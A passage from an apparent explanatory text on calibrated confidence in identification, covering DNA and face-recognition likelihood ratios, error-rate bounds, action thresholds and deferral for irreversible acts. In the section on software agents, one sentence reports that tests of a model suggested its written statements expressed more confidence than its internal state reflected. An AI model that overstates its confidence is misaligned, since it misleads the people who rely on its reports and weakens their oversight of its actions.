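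In Porcedda's worked example, the hidden probabilities are 0.400 for true, 0.233 for false and 0.367 for uncertain. If "uncertain" is left out, the probability of "true" becomes 0.400/(0.400 + 0.233), or 0.632. Suppose a program must act on the statement, perhaps by approving a payment. A wrong action costs 100 and passing the case to a human costs 45. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, or the worst-case cost where the program has a range of probabilities.

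| Probability that the statement is true | Act as if true | Act as if false | Pass to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.632, as Jev reports it | **36.8** | 63.2 | 45 |
| 0.400, after a correction | 60.0 | **40.0** | 45 |
| 0.400 to 0.767, keeping the uncertain part | 60.0 | 76.7 | **45** |

The same output therefore leads to three different actions. In the last row, the uncertain 0.367 could belong to either "true" or "false", so the probability of "true" could be anywhere from 0.400 to 0.767. This makes passing the case on the safest choice.

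Part of the difference comes from the decision rule, because the first two rows use expected loss and the third uses the worst case. A program that took the middle of the range, about 0.58, would calculate an expected loss of 41.7 from acting as if the statement were true, and would go ahead. Keeping the range prevents the mistake only if the program also has a cautious decision rule. Porcedda fitted the hidden option to the same questions used to evaluate it, and acknowledges that the results don't prove that Jev represents such an option internally.

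The arithmetic matters for identification whether or not the theory about Jev is right. Suppose a face search should give 30 percent to one man, 10 percent to another and 60 percent to "nobody on file". If the program drops the last option and rescales the other two, the first man's probability becomes 75 percent. An officer would see him as a strong suspect, even though the person they are looking for is probably not on file.

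### An identification is a chain

All of these forms can describe one step of an identification accurately and still mislead, because an identification usually depends on several steps. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, make this point about voice assistants. An assistant should carry out a spoken command only if the speech was meant for it, the speaker is someone entitled to give the command, and it heard the words correctly. If each has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is

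$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86$$

In one example, a user places a parcel order, and a bystander's "fifty" drowns out the user's "fifteen" for the house number. The probabilities are 0.9 that the order was meant for the assistant, 0.85 that the voice is the account holder's and 0.55 that the house number is right. Their product is about 0.42, so the assistant should ask which number the user meant.

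Systems tend to report their uncertainty about one link in an identification and treat the others as certain. Latif and colleagues tested this on smart-glasses recordings that contained both commands and side talk (speech not addressed to the assistant). On its own, a model acted on 41 percent of the side talk. Requiring high confidence in the words reduced this only to 37 percent, because a system can hear a stranger's words perfectly. Adding an estimate of whether the speech was meant for the assistant reduced it to between 7 and 10 percent, but the system asked more questions and carried out somewhat fewer valid requests. The recordings included no voice samples of the users, so the researchers had to treat the speaker link as certain, setting it to 1, and couldn't test it.

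A DNA identification has at least four links, and each has failed in a known case:

- **Right sample:** the DNA came from the crime. In Adam Scott's case it came from a used plastic tray.
- **Right record:** the profile belongs to the person named on the vial. In Las Vegas, a technician had switched two cousins' vials.
- **Right reading:** the analyst interpreted the data correctly. In Josiah Sutton's case the analyst misjudged a mixture.
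- **Right person:** the match isn't a coincidence. Raymond Easton's was.

If each of the four links has a 0.95 probability of holding, the probability that all four hold is 0.81. A laboratory does much better than that, so suppose the first two links are each 0.999, the reading is 0.99 and the last link is 0.999999. The product is then 0.988, so the chance that at least one link fails is about 1.2 percent, even though the chance of a coincidence is one in a million.

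Strictly, the product is the probability that every step in the identification is correct. If a step is wrong, the named person might still be the right one by chance, but the match is no longer evidence for it.

Multiplying the links' probabilities is always valid if each probability assumes that the earlier links held. For example, the chance of the right sample can be multiplied by the chance of the right record given the right sample. If the probabilities were estimated separately, multiplying them is valid only if the links are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another.

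Even if the links aren't independent, we can bound the probability that the whole chain holds. It can't exceed the probability of the weakest link, so three links of 0.95 give at most 0.95. The chain reaches this upper bound if the links all fail on the same occasions, for example because a noisy recording makes all three wrong. If no two links ever fail together, the failure probabilities add up to 0.15, and the chain holds with probability 0.85. This lower bound is close to the product of the three probabilities, 0.86. For the parcel, the bounds are much wider, from 0.30 to 0.55.

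Shared causes of failure therefore make a chain safer than the product suggests. A chain fails if any link fails, so it fails less often when its links tend to fail together. Shared causes did harm in the earlier cases because repeating a test helps only if one of the tests catches the error. A shared cause can make them all miss it, as it did with Joseph McNeil's three matches.

A mistaken estimate for one link is a more serious problem than dependence between links. In a simulation by Latif and colleagues, several methods that used all three links acted on at most 1.4 percent of side talk. When the researchers inflated the estimates that speech was meant for the assistant, the same methods acted on 7 to 13 percent. Making the links depend on one another instead did not change the ranking of the methods.

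A link that nobody has thought of implicitly gets a probability of 1, the most overconfident estimate possible. In Fargo, the overlooked link was the assumption that the woman pictured on the fake ID was the woman at the bank counter.

### Strength of evidence, or probability of being right?

Many forensic statisticians think that an expert should report only a likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. A 2015 European guideline takes this view. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes that guideline as part of an effort to bring the approach to nearly sixty laboratories. The institute has worked this way since 2010. Its examiners usually put the result in words, such as that the findings are "much more probable" under one hypothesis than under the other. Slides published by NIST summarize the expert's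 task as assessing the findings, "not opining on the competing propositions".

The best argument for this division is that a probability depends on a prior that its user can't see. Suppose engineers calibrate a face-checking system on pairs of photos, half of which show the same person. It gives a new pair a 90 percent probability of showing the same person, or odds of 9 to 1. Since the prior odds in the test were even, the likelihood ratio is 9. A detective then gets the same result for a suspect from a group in which only one in ten is the right person. The prior odds are now 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are even and the correct probability is 50 percent. A likelihood ratio of 9 would have been correct in both cases, assuming the photos were equally good.

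A hidden prior can also lead to double counting. If the system has already raised a suspect's probability because he lives near the scene, a detective who sees only the final probability may count his address again.

Iyer and Lund (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayes' rule calls for the decision maker's own likelihood ratio, and that nothing in the theory allows an expert's ratio to replace it. They want experts to calculate the ratio under various reasonable assumptions and show how much it changes. *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) replies that Iyer and Lund have misunderstood the approach, since everyone agrees that a decision maker shouldn't accept an expert's ratio without further consideration.

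Iyer and Lund's practical advice is sound, whoever is right about the theory. STRmix users reported likelihood ratios from 20,000 to 8 million for one faint DNA sample. With prior odds of one in a million, those ratios give posterior probabilities from 2 to 89 percent. A single figure from that range would be misleading, however carefully the expert explained it.

The reply also depends on someone weighing the ratio against other evidence, as a jury might weigh it against an alibi. When a program acts by itself, nobody does this, so the program must either combine the ratio with a prior or compare it with a fixed cut-off. Using a fixed cut-off means relying on a prior that nobody has chosen. In the railway station example, a flag with a ratio of 1,000 was probably right in the small crowd and probably wrong in the large one.

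A system that acts on an identification therefore needs the probability that the identification is right, whatever confidence its operator requires. The recognition software should report only a likelihood ratio that allows for its own errors. A separate part of the system should hold the prior odds, the chance that the right person isn't on file, and the probabilities for the other steps in the identification, so that after a mistake an investigator can see which number was wrong.

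The earlier estimate that Dillon had about a 1 in 40 chance of being the man at the McDonald's assumed that the man was in the database. If there was only an even chance of that, Dillon's chance falls to about 1 in 80. Both figures depend on a hypothetical rate of false high scores, but a detective who saw that rate and the prior separately would at least know which one to question.

The prior should come from whoever knows the conditions of use. Because the coalition was planning the flights over Iraq, it could have known how many friendly aircraft would be there for each enemy missile, but the Patriot's manufacturer couldn't have.

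## Can a stated confidence be tested?

A tester can check a stated confidence by collecting many identifications, finding out which were right, and comparing the results with what the system claimed. Buckleton, Kruijver and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of STRmix LRs following the method of Hannig et al*, explain the idea with a weather forecaster. If it rains on about half of the days that had a 50 percent forecast, the forecaster is doing a sensible job, at least at that level of confidence. But we learn little from that record about forecasts of 99.9 percent, and DNA laboratories mostly work at the far end of the range. Outcomes are also harder to establish for identifications than for weather, because the police may never learn whether the man they arrested was the man in the video. Most tests therefore use photos or DNA samples whose source the tester already knows.

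### Comparing confidence with outcomes

Suppose a tester gives a face recognition system 100 photos of people whose names she knows. The system names someone in each photo and states a confidence. She groups the answers by confidence and counts the correct ones in each group.

| Stated confidence | Identifications | Correct | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
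| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of identifications in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of identifications in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The result is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 11.5 percentage points. This is the measure that Guo, Pleiss and their colleagues reduced from 16.5 to 1.3 points with temperature scaling.

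Part of a gap may be due to chance. A calibrated system would get about 12 of the 20 answers in the first row right, so 11 is no cause for concern. In the last row it would get 47 or 48 right, and a result as low as 40 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Grouping can also hide a gap. If a system is too confident at 95 percent and too cautious at 85 percent, a tester who groups those answers together may find no gap.

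### Scoring a likelihood ratio

Forensic software usually reports a likelihood ratio, which can't be compared directly with the share of correct answers. The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost. The tester runs the system on pairs that come from the same source and on pairs that don't, and calculates

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_j \log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

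The first sum covers the $N_s$ same-source pairs and penalizes low ratios. The second covers the $N_d$ different-source pairs and penalizes high ones. A perfect system scores 0. A system that always reports a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, scores 1. *Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation* points out that a score above 1 means the ratios are misleading; users would do better to ignore them.

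Suppose a system gives four same-person pairs of photos likelihood ratios of 100, 100, 10 and 10, and four different-person pairs 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. Only the last ratio supports the wrong answer, and the log-likelihood-ratio cost is 0.27. If that ratio were 100, the cost would be 0.91. If it were 1,000, the cost would be 1.32, so in this small test a single confident false match would make the system worse than one that gives every pair a ratio of 1, which has a cost of 1.

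The log likelihood ratio cost has two parts, one from the system's failure to tell true pairs from false ones and one from poor calibration. To separate them, a tester can replace the ratios with the best-calibrated ones that keep the same ranking and then recalculate. The cost that remains is the first part, and the reduction is the second. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated likelihood-ratio systems, 80 of which reported the cost. Nearly all the speaker recognition publications did, as did 86 percent of those on face comparison, where the scores ran from 0.12 to 1.66. None of the DNA publications reported it. The paper suggests that this may be because DNA ratios from good samples are so extreme that every system would score close to zero.

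That explanation points to a weakness in the measure. Suppose a system gives a ratio of one billion to every true pair and to 1 in 1,000 false pairs, and a ratio near zero to all other false pairs. When it reports one billion, the correct ratio is 1,000, because that result is 1,000 times as common among true pairs as among false ones. The system overstates the evidence by a factor of a million, yet its cost is only about 0.015. A calibrated version that reported 1,000 would have a cost of about 0.006, so both look almost perfect.

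### What tests of DNA mixture software found

Hannig, Riman and colleagues (2019), in *Are reported likelihood ratios well calibrated?*, tested calibration more directly. A ratio of 100 should occur 100 times as often for people who contributed to a mixture as for people who didn't, and likewise for every other value. They checked this for two unnamed programs on mixtures of two and three known people. One program overstated the evidence against a suspect more and more as its ratios grew. The other seemed to overstate it by a little less than a factor of ten. They presented these results as an illustration of the method, and had to extrapolate for high ratios because few non-contributors received one. Hannig and Iyer later published a fuller version of the test with confidence intervals.

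*Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* (Riman, Iyer and Vallone, 2021), a larger study that named the programs, compared STRmix and EuroForMix on the same mixtures of two, three and four people. It included 1,257 comparisons with true contributors and 1,257 with non-contributors. The programs were about equally good at telling the two groups apart. But STRmix gave 17 of the non-contributors a ratio above 1, which counts as evidence against them, and EuroForMix did so for 209. With four-person mixtures, EuroForMix did so in almost a third of the non-contributor comparisons. The setting used in the study fits the details of the mixture separately under each hypothesis, which tends to raise non-contributors' ratios toward 1 and sometimes above it. Most of the ratios above 1 were small, and the largest were 167 for EuroForMix and 587 for STRmix.

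STRmix made the opposite mistake more often, giving 26 true contributors a ratio below 1, compared with 6 for EuroForMix. For two of the 26, it reported a ratio of zero, which would mean the person could not have contributed. STRmix works by random sampling, and in both cases the sampling had gone wrong at a single locus. Longer runs on the same data gave ratios of more than 10 billion billion. In casework, analysts check each run for signs of this problem, a check that Riman, Iyer and Vallone could not do for every comparison.

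If a program is calibrated, non-contributors should get a ratio above some value $x$ at most 1/$x$ of the time. In 1,257 comparisons, at most about two should therefore exceed 587, and none did. *Are low LRs reliable?* tested this rule on real and simulated mixtures and found rates well below the limit, which it presents as strong evidence that low ratios are reliable. However, the rule is easy to satisfy because most true contributors get ratios far above $x$. A calibrated program should therefore normally stay well below the limit, and a program that overstated every ratio tenfold might still satisfy the rule.

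### Three million clean trials

Hannig and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough data to demonstrate calibration for very large ratios. A short calculation shows how much would be needed.

Suppose a system makes no false match in $n$ independent trials. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when $pn$ equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. A tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about

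$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system makes no errors in 1,000 trials, testers can rule out error rates above 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claimed error rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without an error, or about 4.7 million if there is one false match.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute carried out 472,127 DNA analyses in five years. Even if someone had verified that every one was correct, the record would have supported an error rate no lower than about 1 in 157,000. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take three million error-free analyses, or about 32 years at the same pace. Supporting one in a billion would take about 32,000 years.

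Face recognition testers can run millions of comparisons in an afternoon, but the rule requires independent trials. Photos of 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs, which overlap because each person appears in 999 of them. If a tester found no match among these pairs and treated them as independent, the rule would give a bound of 1 in 166,500. If she used each person only once, she would have 500 independent pairs and a bound of 1 in 167. The right figure lies between the two, and adding people improves it much more reliably than making more pairs from the same people.

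Analysts calculate a random match probability from the frequencies of genetic variants and a model of inheritance, not by counting false matches. A few hundred or a few thousand people are enough to estimate the frequencies, and the model is well tested, so there is good reason to accept very small probabilities of a coincidental match between strangers. But the model doesn't cover contaminated trays or switched vials, and the rate of those errors can only be found by counting them.

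### Capping the reported number

Many forensic laboratories cap extreme values, reporting no more than a fixed figure whatever the software calculates. *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies, Proficiency Test Results* (Butler, 2024) describes a 2024 proficiency test that shows signs of this. Five participants who used the same DNA kit all reported a ratio of exactly 100 billion, and three others wrote only that theirs was more than a trillion. In an earlier test, one participant reported "more than a million" and offered the actual figure on request.

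These caps are much too high if they are meant to limit reports to what the data support. Suppose a laboratory tests $n$ non-contributors independently and falsely matches none of them. The false positive probability could still be 3/$n$, so the likelihood ratio of a reported match should not exceed about $n$/3. With 3,000 tests, the cap would be 1,000. To report a likelihood ratio of one million, a laboratory would again need three million tests without a false match.

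Capping the likelihood ratio may let a guilty person go free. If the prior odds are 1 to 10 million, a true ratio of one billion gives posterior odds of 100 to 1, while a cap at one million reduces them to 1 to 10. But the higher ratio would be correct only if the laboratory made fewer than about one false match in a billion comparisons, and no laboratory has shown that. A cap also does not correct overstated ratios below it, such as a reported 1,000 when the evidence supports 100.

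Some laboratories also discard ratios close to 1. The Las Vegas police laboratory treats anything between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative, and Sacramento County uses a range of 0.01 to 100. Validation tests had produced misleading results in these ranges. The Las Vegas rule protects an innocent person who gets a ratio of 500, but it also discards a ratio of 0.002, which is good evidence in a suspect's favor. If low ratios are as reliable as *Are low LRs reliable?* claims, laboratories would do better to report them and explain how weak they are.

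### What the public can check

In 2021, NIST published a draft review that aimed to judge the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation methods from data that anyone can examine. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the public validation data lack the detail needed for an independent assessment. The reviewers found validation summaries from only 16 US forensic laboratories. These often presented results as graphs, without the individual likelihood ratios or any indication of how much DNA the contributors had in common. The reviewers also accepted a point from the public comments that a likelihood ratio depends on assumptions, so there is no true value to compare it with. Testers can still check whether a program's ratios are calibrated over many samples.

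Several laboratories replied that outside auditors had already reviewed their data, and invited the NIST team to inspect it. The team declined because the review was meant to find out what a defense expert or a rival scientist could verify, and a private visit would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST. Laboratories are legitimately concerned about the privacy of the people whose DNA they use in tests. Some recent studies avoid this problem by using samples from people who agreed to share their profiles, or anonymous samples from a biobank.

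The draft also counted errors in proficiency tests, in which a company sends laboratories samples with known answers. It listed 80 false negatives and 18 false positives among 110,408 possible responses. In a reply that Butler quotes, Bille and colleagues (2022) called such counts "misleading and uninformative" without the cause of each error. They looked into the causes of 47 wrong answers from tests between 2018 and 2021. In 38, the laboratory had used a method that detected only one of the people in the sample, reported only the male part, or judged the female part too faint to compare. In five more, someone seemed to have ticked the wrong box. According to the test company, no laboratory that said it used mixture software had reported a false positive.

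The reply makes a convincing case that the counts don't measure the quality of the software. But the remaining four errors included one apparent contamination and one apparent sample switch, the same kinds of mistakes that put Adam Scott and Dwayne Jackson in jail. Bille and colleagues call these two errors serious and add, correctly, that they have nothing to do with mixture interpretation, but a defendant needs protection from handling errors as well as interpretation errors.

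NIST's final count, in Butler's supplement, is 121 false negatives and 44 false positives among 175,932 possible responses. That would be a false positive rate of 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000, but Butler warns against using it. In one 2024 test, 17 of the 18 false positives came from a kind of DNA that couldn't distinguish the people involved. The total also includes comparisons in which the person had contributed DNA, so a false positive was impossible, and leaving those out would raise the rate.

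The tests are also easier than real cases. Of 270 test samples, 94 percent contained DNA from only one or two people, usually in large amounts. Participants did much worse on harder samples. When 35 participants examined data from a three-person mixture in which the suspect's DNA was faint, 11 correctly included him, 13 wrongly excluded him and 11 called the result inconclusive. All 35 had given the right answers for a two-person mixture in the same test.

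In 2024, 62 participants analyzed a four-person mixture. Seven wrongly excluded the suspect, and among those who included him and gave a figure, the ratios ranged from about 100 to 10²⁸. The test could not produce a false inclusion, because both people whose profiles the participants had for comparison were in the mixture. Butler notes that there were no false inclusions, but these results don't add to $n$, which should count only tests where the error was possible.

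### Blind tests

Analysts who know they are being tested can take extra care, so in a blind test the sample is disguised as ordinary casework. This checks the whole laboratory, including the people who label the vials and load the trays. A National Research Council committee urged blind proficiency testing in 1992.

A blind test is awkward to arrange because someone has to invent a crime, produce convincing evidence and reference samples, and persuade a police department to submit them. Two tests a year at each of 150 US laboratories would have cost an estimated $450,000 to $3.02 million, or between $1,500 and about $10,000 per test. The United States deferred the program. Las Vegas paid Jackson $1.5 million over one switched pair of vials, which would have funded the cheapest version of the program for more than three years.

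Blind tests could never have confirmed an error rate of one in a million. A program of 300 tests a year would collect 3,000 in a decade, and if none produced a false match, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1 in 1,000. That is also Koehler's estimate of the rate of false matches, which other experts consider far too high. If he was right, the 3,000 tests should have produced about three false matches, provided that each test gave the laboratory a chance to make one. The program could have given both sides some evidence about ordinary casework, which they still lack.

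Police could test face recognition in the same way. A program that compares faces behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, but the officers who choose the photo and read the results may act differently if they know about the test. A department could slip photos with known answers into its ordinary requests, including photos of people who aren't in the database. If an investigator matched one of those people to someone in the database, the department would know that its officers and software had together produced a false match, which a test of the software alone could not show.

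### Agents that state their own confidence

A software agent poses a different testing problem because each of its decisions depends on the ones before. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 papers and finds that most existing methods were designed for single questions and answers. An agent can have calibrated confidence at every step and still mislead its user about the whole task. For example, an agent might be 99 percent sure of each of 50 steps and be right 99 percent of the time at each. The chance that all 50 are right is then 99 percent if the errors always occur together, about 61 percent if they are independent, and 50 percent if no two ever occur in the same task.

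Lin and colleagues therefore measured calibration at several checkpoints during each task. They ran three experiments with four language models, on tasks of up to 50 steps, and compared the agents' stated confidence with a simple baseline that used only the number of steps taken. The stated confidence did not consistently outperform the baseline. Errors at different steps were also related, so multiplying the confidence in each step would have given the wrong confidence for the whole task.

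These experiments measured success at tasks in general, and an agent might be better or worse at judging identities. Still, if an agent's stated confidence can't reliably predict success better than a count of its steps, it is poor grounds for letting the agent delete an account or break into a server. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 had already suggested that a model's written statements can express more confidence than its internal state reflects.

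Lin and colleagues also found that the agents were overconfident late in long tasks, but that this disappeared when they averaged across all checkpoints. Suppose an agent always states 70 percent confidence, but is right 80 percent of the time at early checkpoints and 60 percent at late ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its average confidence matches its average accuracy. But late steps, such as sending the payment after finding the account, often matter most.

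### Groups, places and sensors

The same thing can happen with face recognition. Suppose a system makes 1,000 identifications, each with 90 percent confidence, and 900 are right, so its calibration error is zero. The table divides the results by time of day.

| Photos | Identifications | Correct | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 752 | 94% |
| Night | 200 | 148 | 74% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

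At night the system is overconfident by 16 points, and about one identification in four is wrong. The system is underconfident in daylight, which offsets this in the average, but people whom the police stop at night still face the night error rate. The same problem could arise between old and young people, two cities, or two camera models. It also occurs between human populations in DNA mixture analysis, where false inclusions are more common for groups with less genetic diversity.

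Suppose the police buy the system and use it mostly at night, so 80 percent of its photos are taken then. It is still right 94 percent of the time by day and 74 percent by night, but its overall rate falls to 78 percent, while the screen still shows 90. This is the mildest form of distribution shift, because only the mix of photos has changed. A tester who kept the day and night rows separate could have predicted the drop. If the police install a kind of camera that wasn't in the test, nobody can predict the new rate.

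DNA software shows how much a new instrument can matter. Butler, Iyer and colleagues describe a study in which three laboratories ran the same program on identical data from 265 mixtures. More than 92 percent of the ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. In another study, researchers analyzed 30 samples with both a standard laboratory process and a rapid DNA machine, and then used the same program on the results. For nine of the samples, the two ratios differed by a factor of at least 10 billion. The rapid machine produced weaker signals, and the program is sensitive to signal strength. (The study was research, and Butler, Iyer and colleagues don't recommend rapid machines for mixtures.)

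They recommend judging each case by tests on samples of similar complexity, and consider it inappropriate to apply an overall reliability figure to a particular case. If no such tests exist, good results on harder samples can give some reassurance, so a system that will work at dusk might be tested in the dark. An operator can also keep checking a sample of identifications once the system is in use, but only where someone eventually learns the right answer.

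Testing each group separately takes far more data. Suppose a company runs three million independent trials without a false match and advertises an error rate of one in a million. If only 1 percent of those trials used night cameras, the company has 30,000 night trials, which support a rate no better than 1 in 10,000. To claim one in a million for night cameras, it would need three million night trials without a false match.

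## How sure should a system be before an irreversible act?

A 95 percent chance of having the right person is high enough to justify asking someone's name but far too low to justify shooting them. Whether a system should act therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be as well as on the probability, even when that probability is well tested.

### The action threshold

Suppose a system has identified someone, and the probability that it is right is $p$. Let $C$ be the cost of acting on a wrong identification and $B$ the cost of failing to act on a right one. Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, acting costs $(1-p) \times C$ and holding back costs $p \times B$, so the system should act only if $(1-p) \times C$ is smaller than $p \times B$. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

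$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If a wrong act and a missed one are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.5. If a wrong act is 100 times worse, the threshold is 100/101, or about 0.99.

Put more simply, the rule is that the odds of a correct identification must exceed $C/B$. Lawyers have long argued about standards of proof in similar terms. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the odds of guilt are above 10 to 1, a probability of about 0.91. Thomas Starkie, a later legal writer, put the number at ninety-nine, which gives 0.99. The US Supreme Court has quoted Starkie with apparent approval, and the law professor Richard Friedman, who derived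 the rule for juries, thinks Starkie's figure is closer to the right standard.

These standards are hard to meet, even with a DNA match. The cold hit discussed earlier had a random match probability of one in a billion, but a false positive probability of 1 in 10,000 reduced the posterior odds to about 10 to 1. Those odds barely meet Blackstone's standard and fall far short of Starkie's.

### Asking before acting

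A system usually has a third choice, which is deferral. Let $d$ be the cost of passing a case to a human, and assume for now that the human always gets the answer right. The system should then act without asking only if

$$(1-p) \times C < d$$

Suppose a software agent can permanently delete accounts that belong to a known fraudster. Deleting an innocent person's account costs 10,000, leaving the fraudster's account open costs 100, and asking an employee costs 1. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, with the lowest in bold.

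| Probability that the account is the fraudster's | Delete | Do nothing | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9,950 | **0.5** | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 50 | **1** |
| 0.995 | 50 | 99.5 | **1** |
| 0.99995 | **0.5** | 100 | 1 |

If the agent can't ask the employee, it should delete the account at any probability above 0.99. When it can ask, it should delete without asking only above 0.9999, because asking takes so little effort. Below 0.01, it should leave the account alone without asking.

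Few systems could justify a confidence of 0.9999. Suppose the agent makes 3,000 identifications in testing without a mistake. By the 3/*n* rule, its error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The expected loss from deleting an account could then be 10, ten times the loss from asking. The agent would need about 30,000 identifications without a mistake to support 0.9999.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is a pessimistic upper limit and the true rate is probably lower, but a more generous estimate still doesn't justify deletion. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened in $n$ trials, puts it at 1/($n$ + 2). After 3,000 clean trials this is about 1 in 3,000, and the expected loss from deletion is still 3.3.

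If the 1 in 1,000 is a false positive probability, the match has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which produces posterior odds of 9,999 to 1 only if the prior odds were already about 10 to 1. The agent could therefore delete an account without asking only if there was strong evidence against the account's owner before the match.

### Waiting for more evidence

Suppose the agent is 99.5 percent sure that an account belongs to a fraudster, no employee is available until morning, and bank records that will settle the question arrive tomorrow. Leaving a fraudster's account open overnight does 5 units of harm. Deleting the account now does 50 units of harm on average, and waiting does about 5.

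Waiting is better here because a deletion is permanent. If the agent could suspend the account and restore it tomorrow, and a day's wrongful suspension did 20 units of harm, the expected harm of suspending it now would be only 0.005 × 20, or 0.1 units. With the same probability in each case, the agent should suspend the account at once but wait before deleting it. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open. A system that compares only "delete now" with "never delete" omits this benefit.

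New evidence doesn't have to be perfect to be worth waiting for. Let $r$ be the share of wrong identifications that it would expose, and $w$ the harm from the delay if the identification is right. If the evidence never clears a guilty person by mistake, waiting is better when

$$(1-p) \times r \times C > p \times w$$

If the bank records would expose 80 percent of mistakes, the left side is 40 and the right side is about 5, so the agent should still wait. If they would expose none, waiting has no benefit. The second DNA test in Adam Scott's case could not expose the mistake because it used the same contaminated extract.

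The argument for waiting weakens when delay does irreversible harm of its own. A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether an object was a missile. If it was, waiting any longer meant letting it hit, so delay would do as much harm as never firing. The threshold for firing is then $C/(B+C)$ again. With the hypothetical odds of 1 to 4 that a "missile" label was right, the crew may fire under this rule if a missile would do more than four times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If only lives count and the aircraft carries two people, the missile would have to kill more than eight. Firing could therefore be the better choice even when the crew would probably be killing their own side. The best remedy is to avoid facing that choice, for example by giving the battery its full communications equipment.

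Police are seldom under that kind of pressure. Delay can do serious harm when a man has tried to lure a child away from a restaurant, because he may do it again. But nine months passed between the incident in Jacksonville Beach and Robert Dillon's arrest, so taking a few more days to request the restaurant's mobile ordering records would have added little to the danger.

### Thresholds in robots and software agents

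The choice of threshold may matter more than the measure of uncertainty, which engineers have put much effort into improving. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compared seven measures on programs that recognize what a person is doing, for example from a head-mounted camera. On one set of recordings with seven activities, the program was wrong 36.5 percent of the time. When it acted only on the most confident tenth of its predictions, the error rate fell to 19.9 percent. Switching from one common measure to another changed accuracy by less than half a percent.

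The researchers then connected the program to a simulated robot that had to steer through a narrow passage or stop and wait. As they loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 7.2 to 35.2 percent. The simulation turned activities into "left", "straight" and "right" by an arbitrary rule, so the collision rates mean little for real robots. The comparison between thresholds and measures is more convincing because the recordings showed the same pattern.

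Their method for choosing a threshold adds up the costs of errors and deferrals, and it leads to the same rule as $(1-p) \times C < d$. The most confident tenth has an error rate of 19.9 percent, so under this rule the robot may act alone only if an error costs less than about five times as much as a deferral, which would exclude every irreversible act.

A threshold also fails when the system is confident for the wrong reason. When Gaus and colleagues showed the program activities it had never been trained on, its average confidence was 73.8 percent, compared with 66.3 percent for familiar ones, so a stricter threshold wouldn't reliably stop such errors. In a face search, the equivalent is a stranger who resembles someone in the database.

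Engineers who choose a threshold by trial may pick one that did well by luck. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, guard against this with a statistical test. Their programs turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's movements, and ask an expert for the next movement when their uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The researchers set an acceptable failure rate and try ten thresholds on the same practice tasks. For each threshold, they calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. A threshold passes if that probability is at most 0.5 percent. This is a tenth of the usual 5 percent, because testing ten thresholds gives ten chances for one to pass by luck. Of the thresholds that pass, they use the one that results in the fewest requests for help.

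If the acceptable failure rate is 10 percent, a system that completes 50 tasks without a failure still narrowly misses the test's standard, because a system with that failure rate would do as well by luck 0.52 percent of the time. Certifying a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 53,000 tasks without a failure.

The researchers set much lower targets in their experiments, with success rates between 35 and 80 percent. The robot arm met them in 11 of 12 settings, asking for help at between 14 and 66 percent of its decision points. With one of the three programs, it completed 72.0 percent of tasks on average when it chose when to ask, compared with 65.5 percent when it asked equally often but at random. With 400 practice tasks instead of 50, it asked for help 45.9 percent of the time instead of 55.1 percent, with about the same success. But the experiments were simulated, and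 the "expert" was another trained program that answered at once and never got tired.

Neither study varied the threshold from one action to the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a software agent should vary it. In their example, an agent remembers a delivery address from sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. It can reasonably use the address to send printed documents, but should check it before sending something valuable.

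By their formula, an agent should sometimes skip the check. If the 0.72 is accurate, the address has a 28 percent chance of being wrong. Suppose that declining to ship carries a loss of 10, and that a check carries a loss of 1 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time.

| Cost of delivering to the wrong address | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than about 17 | Ship without checking |
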